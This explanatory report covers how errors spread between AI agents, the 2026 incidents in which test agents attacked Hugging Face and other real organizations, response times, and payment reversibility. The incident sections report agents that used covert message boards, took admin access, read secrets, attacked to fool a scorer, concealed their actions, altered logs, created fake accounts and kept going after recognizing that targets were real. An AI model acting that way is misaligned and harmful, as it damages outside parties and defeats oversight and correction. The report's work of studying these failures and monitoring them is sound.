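*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured both fan-out and generation time in 12 additional runs, each simulating 30 personal assistants rather than the 3 to 12 in its main experiments. The assistants never spoke to each other and shared only the files their users asked them to read or write. Assistants that caught the instruction in the first 15 rounds passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. Those that caught it in the next 15 rounds passed it to an average of 0.4 to 0.9, partly because fewer unaffected assistants remained.

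The median generation time was 9 or 10 rounds for all four models. It depended mainly on how often users gave their agents work, so a faster model would hardly have shortened it. This supports the view that the frequency of tasks can matter more than the delay per step. However, the rounds have no length in minutes, and a company that gives its agents work continuously would remove most of the wait.

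The number of affected agents rose by about one every two rounds and did not accelerate. The runs cannot show whether growth would be exponential in a larger population, because they lasted at most 55 rounds, which is only five or six generations, and a group of 30 agents soon runs out of targets.

Averages also hid large differences between agents. More than half of the affected agents passed the instruction to nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the spread. One file kept affecting new readers for 41 rounds. Removing such a file early could prevent much of the spread, whereas repairing the agent that wrote it would leave the file in circulation.

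Not every instruction spreads. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents met in pairs and had their conversations wiped between meetings. An agent that had saved the instruction in its main settings file passed it on in 55% of meetings, so it would need about two meetings to keep the spread going. Some models almost always refused to pass it on, and a short warning in the agents' settings made them nearly immune. The researchers also found several attempts to spread instructions this way on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, but none was very successful. For instructions of this kind, the fan-out in the real world may currently be below 1.

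*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents continue harmful work that another agent began. Across 20 scenarios, agents based on four models took harmful actions in 0 to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95% of tasks where they inherited half-finished harmful work. The experiment did not test whether agents pass such work on to others or how often they start it unprompted.

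The same paper cites figures from a real case, the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. These totals are not enough to calculate a generation time or a fan-out, because some agents may have found the board independently.

### Missing measurements between firms

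None of these experiments measured how an ordinary business error spreads between agents at different firms. Most used instructions that researchers had designed to spread. A wrong price or an oversized order contains no instruction to copy it, and it may shrink or change at each firm. For example, if the fan company orders too many motors, the motor maker orders too much copper wire, and a wire supplier with spare stock might fill that order without ordering more.

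A firm can calculate its own generation time from its logs, but it needs its counterparties' records to calculate the fan-out. Reid and colleagues warn that when an error arrives from another organization's agent, the receiving firm cannot see or control the route it took. Firms could solve part of this problem by giving each order a reference number that is attached to every further order it causes. They could then count how many counterparties acted on a faulty order and measure how long each took.

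Before a real failure happens, a group of firms could study how errors spread by connecting test copies of their agents, inserting a harmless error such as a misplaced decimal point, and recording where it goes. They would have to repeat the test with several kinds of error. They would also have to report the results for each firm, because a few well-connected firms might cause most of the spread.

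If the fan-out were reliably below 1, most errors would die out after a few firms, however fast the agents were. If it were around 3, the generation time would determine whether staff could stop a failure in time. At half an hour per generation, staff who need 70 minutes could stop it while it was still small. At five minutes per generation, the failure could reach millions of agents in those 70 minutes, if there were that many, so only an automatic halt would be fast enough.

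## How long organizations take to notice, trace and stop agent failures

The 70 minutes that the fan company's staff took to respond was an invented figure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic published the dates, and sometimes the exact minutes, of real incidents with language-model agents. All the agents were being tested on how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, and some ended up attacking real organizations.

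These reports put numbers on the four parts of a response: notice, trace, decide and stop. Clock times below are in Coordinated Universal Time.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to the company's summary, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first took place at 02:28 on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, so the average pace was

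387,960 seconds ÷ 17,600 actions = 22 seconds per action

A single agent taking 20 seconds per step, as in the earlier examples, could have matched this pace, yet about 700 agents took part. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, explains that they joined gradually. The count of actions also omits any that Hugging Face could not recover, so the true pace may have been faster.

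The pace also varied widely. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, lists 1,135 actions on Friday, or one every 76 seconds, and 7,677 on Saturday, or one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), but the agents could quickly try something else.

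The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on Saturday. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from one of the servers to 04:38 that morning in its technical report on the incident. By 22:43 the agents had full control of several groups of servers, according to noze.

The exact time when Hugging Face noticed is less clear, because its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday, the staff noticed between midnight and 14:14 that day, because the agents' last action came after the security team had cut off their network access. On that assumption, noticing took between 43 and 58 hours, and stopping the agents took 14 hours at most.

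Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up parts of the attack during the weekend, but noze reports that nothing connected these signals or raised their priority while it was going on. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

With that change, an alert might have reached someone a few minutes after 04:38 on Saturday. Even if the staff had then needed the full 14 hours, they would have finished at about 19:00, almost four hours before the agents gained control of several groups of servers. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the first leak would have looked serious enough to wake someone.

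### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had much more time than Hugging Face, because it had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared file service, and also saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the file service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test run.

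OpenAI's staff had therefore noticed a problem and traced it to the right test two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the response failed at the third part, the decision.

A second chance came a week later, when the agents used the file service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They took the service offline that day, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

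According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed or how significant it was. The 27 June responders had already found it, but more than a week later the information had not reached the leaders making the decisions.

An alert about OpenAI's own systems at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July finally led the company to stop the agents. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time the agents gained more control over OpenAI's research systems and, at 14:43, read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

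Responders still had to clean up after stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut off 311 areas of the file service that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The clean-up was needed because agents based on a different model had found material left by earlier agents on 19 July and used it to regain administrator access. If a company switches off its agents but leaves their messages and accounts in place, the same failure may happen again.

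### One incident, two investigations

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents were behind it but not whose they were. It had already reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Neither company knew at that point that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

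OpenAI's responders connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face by accident on 20 July. They found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attackers had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI adds that Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

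Tracing the attack to its source took nine days from the break-in, according to OpenAI's dates. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) gives a slightly longer time. The tracing was slow because each company had only part of the evidence, and because OpenAI began its own investigation only after the alert of 19 July. The fan company's 300 suppliers, with their separate orders, would also have had only part of the evidence each. Once both companies were investigating, they found the connection within a day.

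Hugging Face cut the agents off without knowing where they came from. A victim can often protect its own systems this way. But the agents kept running at OpenAI for another six days and could have attacked someone else. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had broken into accounts at four publicly available services, and that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

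Working out why the agents had attacked took longer still. In late July, Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. A month later, researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research concluded otherwise. According to Forlini's account of their findings, the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company needs this explanation to prevent another attack, although staff could stop this one without it.

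### An hour at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident within days. It ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The most serious was an attempt to insert harmful code into a public software project.

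This behaviour began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and the team in charge of the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then went through every run over the following hours and days to find out what had happened.

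AISI was fast because it stopped the test before tracing the failure. It had little to lose, since the only harm was the interruption. A company whose agents serve customers would lose business whenever it stopped them, so it might hesitate.

Before the alert, however, the agents had gone unnoticed for two to three and a half days. General security monitoring caught them. AISI had no system that monitored the test itself as it ran, and is now adding one.

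The maintainer of the software project, who was outside AISI, also helped by refusing to approve the agent's code, even after the agent used fake accounts it had created to urge approval. The agent was still running when someone publicly questioned its code, because it responded by editing its earlier posts. The project therefore had protection before AISI stopped the agent. The maintainer only had to check one contribution before accepting it, as a manager might check an unusual order, and did not have to detect a spreading failure or find its source.

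### Anthropic's search through old records

Anthropic discovered its incidents only because it searched for them. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, it began reviewing 141,006 past test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

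Those early incidents had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April they happened. Anthropic tried to inform the three affected organizations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had detected the incidents either.

By then the runs had long since ended, so stopping the tests only prevented new incidents. Agents can finish a harmful task within hours, so a company that reads its records weeks later can only repair the damage.

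An automatic system responded to one of the three incidents long before Anthropic discovered it, but still too late to prevent harm. A Claude model published a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of software for the programming language Python, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real computers had downloaded and run it, and the model had used what it obtained from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.

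In some of these runs, the agents were the first to notice that something was wrong, but they did not always stop. In all four runs of one incident, the oldest model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped on its own when it reached the same conclusion. Stopping within a step or two of noticing would be the fastest possible response. But the models faced different situations, and Anthropic warns against concluding too much from three incidents.

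### Where the time went

The table compares the four organizations. Each time runs from the break-in for Hugging Face, from the first recovered action on 9 July for OpenAI, and from the first known incident for the other two. It ends when staff had cut off the agents or, at OpenAI, had begun to stop them.

| Organization | Time to notice | Time from noticing to stopping | Noticing as a share of the total | Tracing |
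|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 43 to 58 hours | up to 14 hours | at least 75% | Source known 7 days after the stop |
| OpenAI | 10 days 10 hours | 5 h 34 min | 98% | Link to Hugging Face found the next day |
| AISI | 2 to 3½ days | under 1 hour | at least 98% | Full review took hours to days |
| Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks | same day | at least 98% | All three incidents found the next day |

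In every case, most of the time passed before the organization noticed the failure. Each organization could stop the agents without first finding the cause, so slow tracing mostly delayed warnings to others. At Knight Capital, by contrast, staff saw the trouble early but spent most of an hour searching for its cause while the system kept trading.

The result for OpenAI depends on which alert is counted as the start. Counting from 27 June, when its staff noticed unusual activity, responders took 22 days to stop the runs for good. By that measure, OpenAI noticed and traced the problem quickly, and nearly all of the delay came from the decision not to stop and the restart on 7 July.

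How slow agents must be for people to stop a failure depends on how long staff take to respond. With a fan-out of 3, staff who need 58 hours can keep a generation of affected agents below 100 only if each generation takes about 14 hours. If staff were alerted immediately and then worked as fast as AISI, 14 minutes per generation would be enough. Few business processes take 14 hours to pass an order on, but many could take 14 minutes, particularly if they include an approval.

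Hugging Face would still have benefited if the agents had been slower. The agents took about 12,700 actions from Saturday to Monday. At a tenth of the speed, the same actions would have taken 26 days, and the security team would have cut the agents off about a tenth of the way through. This supports the view that slowness gives people time, at least for failures that take thousands of actions.

But it assumes that staff would have noticed slower agents just as soon, when they may be harder to notice. OpenAI discovered the agents' administrator access on 5 July because the agents had used the file service so heavily that it broke down. Agents working at a tenth of the speed might not have caused an outage. Alerts that depend on unusual volumes of activity can miss slower agents for the same reason. If detection time increases in proportion to the slowness of the failure, people gain nothing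 from the slower pace.

### AI that reads the logs

Because noticing failures takes so long, many companies hope that AI monitoring will speed it up. Hugging Face credits AI with helping it detect and trace the attack. A language model separates real threats from noise in its security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the attack. AI agents then reconstructed what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face estimates took hours instead of days.

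The second estimate is easy to believe, because a person who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The logs were also hard to read. A simple search found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, according to noze.

But faster log analysis mainly shortened tracing, and the security team could cut the agents off without a complete reconstruction. The AI that sorted the alerts was working on detection, which mattered most, and it still took at least 43 hours to produce a warning that led to action. It may well have been faster than people alone, since the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into never noticed the break-ins, but nobody has compared the two under the same conditions.

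AI tools can also fail when people need them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident. Otherwise they may spend the first hours of a response looking for one.

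OpenAI is trying to notice failures sooner and decide faster how to respond. Its new system monitors agents' written reasoning and actions during tests and training. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the flag was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the agents. A response that meets both targets would take about an hour, similar to AISI's.

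OpenAI also estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it is the company's own, made after it had studied the incident in detail. A fairer test would use incidents that the system's designers had not seen.

The rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitor. On 27 June the staff had an alert and a correct explanation of it, but let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have needed a reason to let it continue, and they could not have dismissed the alert as a false alarm because the activity was real.

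How well such a rule works depends on the number of false alarms. Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006. Suppose a monitor had caught all six but had also wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless runs. That would be about 141 false alarms, or more than 20 for every real one. Staff who see that many may start to dismiss alerts without looking closely. Pausing 141 test runs for half an hour each would take up only about 70 hours of testing time. The same number of pauses could be expensive for a company whose agents fill customers' orders, and the company would then have a reason to go back to the old rule.

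OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff on duty do not respond to an alert within a short time. This would keep a test from running through a weekend when nobody answers.

### AI that makes the repairs

Some people would go further and let AI agents fix problems without waiting for a person. Boris Tane, who founded a company based on this idea, argues that agents can already do most of the work of engineers on call for outages. In his proposal, an agent investigates each alert, repairs what it can, and prepares the evidence and calls a person only when it meets a new kind of problem.

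In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) expects AI agents to repair system failures well most of the time and very badly once in a while. He accepts that a system has to be complex to handle many kinds of failure, and that agents may be good at the job for this reason. But complex systems are also harder for people to understand. He worries that agents will meet a failure too difficult for them, try to repair it anyway and make it worse. When people finally join in, they will have to understand the original problem and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

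A simple calculation shows how both men could be right. Suppose an agent takes five minutes to deal with a failure and succeeds in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, its attempts add two hours of confusion before the fan company's staff can begin their usual 70-minute response. The average response time is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (5 + 120 + 70) = 24 minutes

This average is about a third of the time the staff would need on their own, but each difficult failure takes 195 minutes instead of 70. The fan company had almost two hours to cancel its parts orders. Its staff would have met that deadline every time without the agent, but would miss it in one case out of ten with the agent. A company that looked only at its average response time would think it had solved the problem.

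Those numbers are invented, and Hochstein's warning is a prediction. None of the July 2026 incidents involved a faulty automated repair, and the faulty repair at Knight Capital was made by people.

Hochstein's argument applies to agents that have permission to change things. An agent that only reads logs, like the ones at Hugging Face, cannot make the failure itself worse, although it can mislead the people who rely on it. Pausing the affected agents is also much simpler than repairing a system, and people can easily undo it. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by letting AI monitor systems, explain failures and pause agents, while leaving the repairs to people. It could also require any agent that attempts repairs to hand over to staff after, say, ten minutes, with a list of every change it had made, so that the agent could not add two hours of confusion.

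### Test incidents and business failures

All of these incidents were break-ins by agents under test. None of the reports describes a failure that passed between different companies' trading or purchasing agents, so there is no measured response time for failures like the one in the fan company example.

Such a failure may still have happened. By mid-2026 few companies had deliberately connected their agents to other firms' agents, and a company that catches a mistaken order has no reason to publish a report about it. The organizations behind the July reports had unusual reasons to be open, because their agents had attacked outsiders.

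Organizations may notice ordinary business errors sooner than the long delays in July suggest, because a mistaken order might be easier to notice than an attack. Some of OpenAI's agents deliberately concealed what they had done and tried to alter records of their actions, according to Forlini. A purchasing agent that orders too many motors usually leaves an accurate record in the accounts, with an amount that anyone can compare with the budget.

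But other differences suggest that most businesses would be slower. OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI all have security specialists who understand AI agents, which most companies that buy motors lack. Stopping a test run also causes little disruption, so the hour that AISI needed is probably close to the best a business could achieve.

As with the famous market failures, the published incidents probably overrepresent slow responses. Anthropic's review partly avoids this problem because it covered all 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, but the company found only three incidents, too few to estimate a typical response time.

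### Records that would give an answer

Companies should record when the first sign of a failure appeared, when they noticed it and when the agents stopped. They should also record when a person read the first alert, when someone decided to stop the agents, when the last harmful action took place, when they identified the source and when they told each affected company. Anyone could then work out which part of the response was slowest. The public reports from July leave out some of the most important times, such as the hour when Hugging Face noticed the attack.

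The records should include alerts that led to no action, and the reason no one acted. Without them, people can mistake a slow decision for a failure to notice. The alert of 27 June changes the conclusion about what went wrong, and it is known only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

When a failure crosses between organizations, each has to supply the times it recorded. Hugging Face's records alone would have shown an attack that ended on 13 July, while OpenAI's would have shown a problem that began with an alert on its own systems on 19 July.

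Someone independent should also check the times. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they studied the agents' behaviour. Their review covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had chosen, so it left out the decision of 27 June and the response that began on 19 July. The times for both come from OpenAI alone. Before the review, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports.

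Companies could measure their response times before a real failure by placing a harmless error in an agent's work, without telling the staff on duty, and timing how long the staff take to notice it and stop the agent. Some of these exercises should take place at night and on weekends, because the attack on Hugging Face, the first unauthorized actions at AISI and the decisive alert at OpenAI all came on a Saturday or Sunday.

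If companies usually noticed such errors within minutes, a delay of 20 or 200 seconds per step could give staff enough time to stop a failure before it reached the next firm. If they usually took two days, as Hugging Face did, slow agents would help only against failures that need thousands of actions, because a single mistaken order would be noticed far too late to recall.

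## How soon the harm can no longer be undone

The intervention window closes when serious harm becomes permanent, which can happen after a single action. If an agent sends money that nobody can recall, the loss is permanent whether the agent's next step takes a second or an hour.

A long failure with many errors can also be harmless. Suppose an agent enters one wrong price per second in a shop's draft catalogue for six hours. That makes 21,600 wrong prices, but if nobody has published the catalogue, staff can restore the previous day's version in a few minutes.

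### How long payments stay reversible

FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, runs day and night. Once the receiving bank accepts a payment, FedNow moves the money between the two banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve. According to the *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025), the payment becomes final when FedNow records that transfer. Before the service opened, the Federal Reserve's *Asked and answered* (2021) estimated that most payments would settle in a few seconds and set a limit of 20 seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back within 60 days, but the receiving bank can refuse. A receiving bank with doubts can accept a payment without crediting its customer, and then has until midnight on the next working day to report its decision.

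The older ACH network sends payments between American banks in batches. A company that accidentally sends a payment twice can reverse the second one within five business days, according to Lead Bank's *ACH Returns*. A consumer's bank has 60 days to return a withdrawal the consumer never authorized, according to *Which 60 Days is It?* from Nacha, the organization that writes the ACH rules. But a payment by a customer's own agent may not count as unauthorized, since the customer gave the agent permission to pay.

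Customers can dispute card payments for months afterward. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the time limits for disputes when a seller goes bankrupt before delivering.

Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Payments in them are recorded on a blockchain, which many computers maintain together. *Blockchain confirmations*, by Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, explains that each new block of transactions makes earlier ones harder to reverse. Circle waits for a set number of blocks before it treats a payment as final. The wait protects against the network replacing recent blocks, but does not give the sender time to cancel.

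Agents can pay with stablecoins through x402, a system that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in 2025. A website replies to an agent's request with a price, the agent sends the money, and the website delivers the data or service. The blockchain operators Avalanche and Stellar Development Foundation advertise settlement within seconds. CryptoSlate compares x402 to cash because the network cannot reverse a payment, and the seller can give a refund only by sending a new one. According to Crossmint's *What is x402*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a broader standard, uses x402 for stablecoins and also supports cards and bank transfers. How soon a payment becomes irreversible therefore depends on which method the agent uses.

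| Payment | Time until the payment is final or the deadline to reverse it passes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instant bank payment (FedNow) | A few seconds | Federal Reserve |
| Batch bank payment sent twice by mistake (ACH) | 5 business days | Lead Bank |
| Unauthorized withdrawal from a consumer's account (ACH) | 60 days | Nacha |
| Visa payment to a seller that went bankrupt before delivering | 120 days from the expected delivery, at most 540 from the payment | Visa |
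| USDC on the Solana blockchain | 13 seconds | Circle |
| USDC on the Ethereum or Base blockchain | 3 minutes | Circle |
| Agent's x402 payment on Avalanche | 2 seconds | Avalanche |
| Agent's x402 payment on Stellar | 5 seconds | Stellar Development Foundation |

A period of 120 days is about five million times as long as 2 seconds. The choice of payment method can therefore make a bigger difference than replacing a high-frequency trading program with TradingAgents, which took more than two million times as long to decide.

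### One faulty order, paid in two ways

Suppose an American hotel chain has 500 hotels, each with its own purchasing agent. Head office sends out a new supplier list that includes a linen company that has just gone bankrupt but whose website still takes orders. Every agent places the same $2,000 order for towels, due in ten days. The chain will lose $1 million unless it gets its money back.

Each agent reads the list, places the order and pays, taking 20 seconds for each step. The agents all work at the same time. Trouble first shows up as orders in the chain's records. An instant transfer is assumed to settle in 5 seconds.

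| Event | Instant transfer | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start reading the list | 0 s | 0 s |
| Orders appear in the records; window opens | 40 s | 40 s |
| Agents finish paying | 60 s | 60 s |
| Window closes | 65 s | Day 130 |
| Length of the window | 25 seconds | 130 days |

The window is about 450,000 times as long when the agents pay by card, although they work at the same speed. With cards, the chain doesn't need to monitor its agents, because staff will notice on the tenth day that no towels have arrived and will still have 120 days to dispute the payments. Even if the chain took 16 weeks to discover the problem, as Anthropic may have done with its earliest incident, it would have 18 days left to dispute them.

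With instant transfers, the fan company's 70-minute response would come far too late. Agents that took 200 seconds per step would extend the window only to 205 seconds. To give staff 70 minutes, the payment step alone would have to last almost that long.

Slower steps would help if a single agent placed the orders for all 500 hotels one after another. Each order would take a minute, so the agent would need more than eight hours. Staff who stopped it after 70 minutes would lose $140,000 on 70 orders and save the other $860,000. At 2 seconds per step, the agent would have paid for all 500 orders before they could stop it.

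The long window for disputing a card payment also depends on what went wrong. If the hotels had ordered and received ten times too many towels, they could not have disputed the payments for non-delivery. Similarly, the fan company's suppliers would have been left with their parts no matter how anyone had paid for them.

### Data, passwords and deleted records

Some harms have no fixed deadline, such as a settlement date, for undoing them. If an agent posts a customer list on a public website, the company can delete the page but not copies that strangers have made. The harm can no longer be undone once someone copies the list, which may happen within seconds or never, and the company may have no way to find out whether it has happened.

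A leaked password is easier to deal with because the company can replace it. This prevents further use but doesn't undo what an intruder has already done with it. Hugging Face cancelled the credentials taken in July 2026 only after the attackers had used them. To prevent any harm, a company has to replace the password before the intruder first uses it, and an intruder that is itself an agent might do that in its next step.

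Deleted records can be recovered as long as a good backup of them exists. Suppose a company makes a backup every night and keeps it for 30 days. If an agent deletes an old customer file, staff have about a month to notice and restore it before the last backup containing it expires and the loss becomes permanent, even if the agent does nothing more. But if the agent deletes orders that arrived that morning, no backup contains them and the loss is permanent at once. Whatever the speed of its agents, a company can give staff more time by keeping backups longer, and can protect newer records by making backups more often.

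### Trades cancelled in 2010 and kept in 2012

The stock market failures of 2010 and 2012 both involved trades that took a tiny fraction of a second, but exchanges treated the two failures very differently afterwards.

After the crash of 6 May 2010, exchange officials waited until the market closed to agree on which trades to cancel. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, told Congress that they chose trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades but let many more stand at badly depressed prices. For example, an investor who sold a share for $17 when its last price before 2:40 was $40 lost $23, because the price had fallen by less than 60%.

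The exchanges' rules would have allowed them to cancel trades as little as 10% away from the earlier price. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) says the unclear choice of a 60% threshold added to investors' confusion. BATS, one of the exchanges, said that agreeing on the percentage had delayed the announcement. The SEC then approved a trial of stricter rules. When an event affected 20 or more stocks and no trading pause applied, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price.

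Knight Capital's faulty software traded in 154 stocks in August 2012. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. Cancellation depended mainly on how far a price had moved, and a mistaken order at a normal price did not qualify. Most of Knight's trades were evidently too close to normal prices to qualify.

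Most of Knight's trades were final as soon as they happened, so staff could limit the damage only by preventing more of them. In the 2010 crash, some investors who had sold at absurd prices got their shares back, even though nobody had intervened until the crash was over.

Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, thought this was wrong. "If it was an error, you should be able to fix an error," he said, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). But the SEC's chair saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistake, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Her argument is stronger for trades at ordinary prices, because someone who had sold shares to Knight at a fair price had done nothing wrong and might already have spent the money.

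### The cost of undoing a failure

A long deadline can give a false sense of security, because undoing a failure across many firms also takes time. Staff have to start early enough to finish before the deadline:

latest start = deadline − time needed to undo everything

If the hotel chain needs 15 minutes to prepare each card dispute, 500 disputes take 125 hours. One employee can finish in 16 working days, well within the 120 days after the expected delivery. If the agents had instead sent 500 correct ACH payments twice, one employee spending 15 minutes on each reversal could reverse only 160 of the duplicates in five eight-hour days. The chain would need four people working from the first day, unless its bank could reverse the payments together.

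Reversing a transaction can also pass the loss to someone else. If the hotels get their money back through card disputes, the linen company's card-processing bank probably has to cover it, because the company is bankrupt and cannot repay it. Four commenters on the 2010 rules warned the SEC that cancelling trades could harm traders who had offset one trade with another.

For example, suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $10 during a crash and sells them at $25. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the trader still has to deliver 1,000 shares. If the price has since recovered to $40, buying them costs $40,000, and the trader loses $15,000 instead of making $15,000. The commenters wanted exchanges to adjust the prices of faulty trades instead of cancelling them, so that traders would keep their positions. Fear of cancellation can also make a crash worse, since it was one of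 the factors trading firms considered in 2010 before they resumed buying.

This objection matters most when the recipient has already acted on the payment. A motor maker that still has the fan company's money can return it without much harm, but one that has spent it on copper wire would take a loss. The time for reversing a payment without much harm may therefore end when the recipient acts on it, well before the official deadline. Even so, the hotels would be much better off with a slow dispute than with a final payment to a bankrupt company.

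### How agents pay today

Agents already make millions of final payments, but most are tiny. Plisio's *What Is x402?* cites a report by the trading firm Keyrock, which counted about 176 million blockchain payments by agents between May 2025 and April 2026, worth $73 million in total. Spark's *x402* gives Coinbase's figures of 165 million payments worth roughly $50 million, with 69,000 active agents. The average payment was between 30 and 42 cents.

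A single mistake of that size hardly matters, but a stuck agent could repeat it for hours. Hugging Face may have taken as long as 58 hours to notice its intruders. An agent that paid 41 cents every 20 seconds for that long would lose about $4,300, and 500 such agents would lose more than $2 million in payments that could not be reversed.

These totals don't show how often people are unable to intervene because a payment is already final. To measure that, companies and payment providers would need to publish how much money agents send by each method. If a company's agents spent $1 million a month, 98% by card and 2% by instant transfer, at most $20,000 would become final before staff who took 70 minutes to respond could act. If instant transfers made up 60%, that amount would be up to $600,000.

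Records of mistakes would be even more useful than records of spending, since agents may make more errors with some kinds of payment than with others. For each mistaken payment, a company could record when it became final, when someone noticed it and how much money came back. Banks could report how often they agree to return a FedNow payment. If most of the lost money was in payments that became final within seconds, slower agents would rarely have saved it. If most of it could have been recovered for days but staff missed the deadline, the company would need to notice mistakes sooner.
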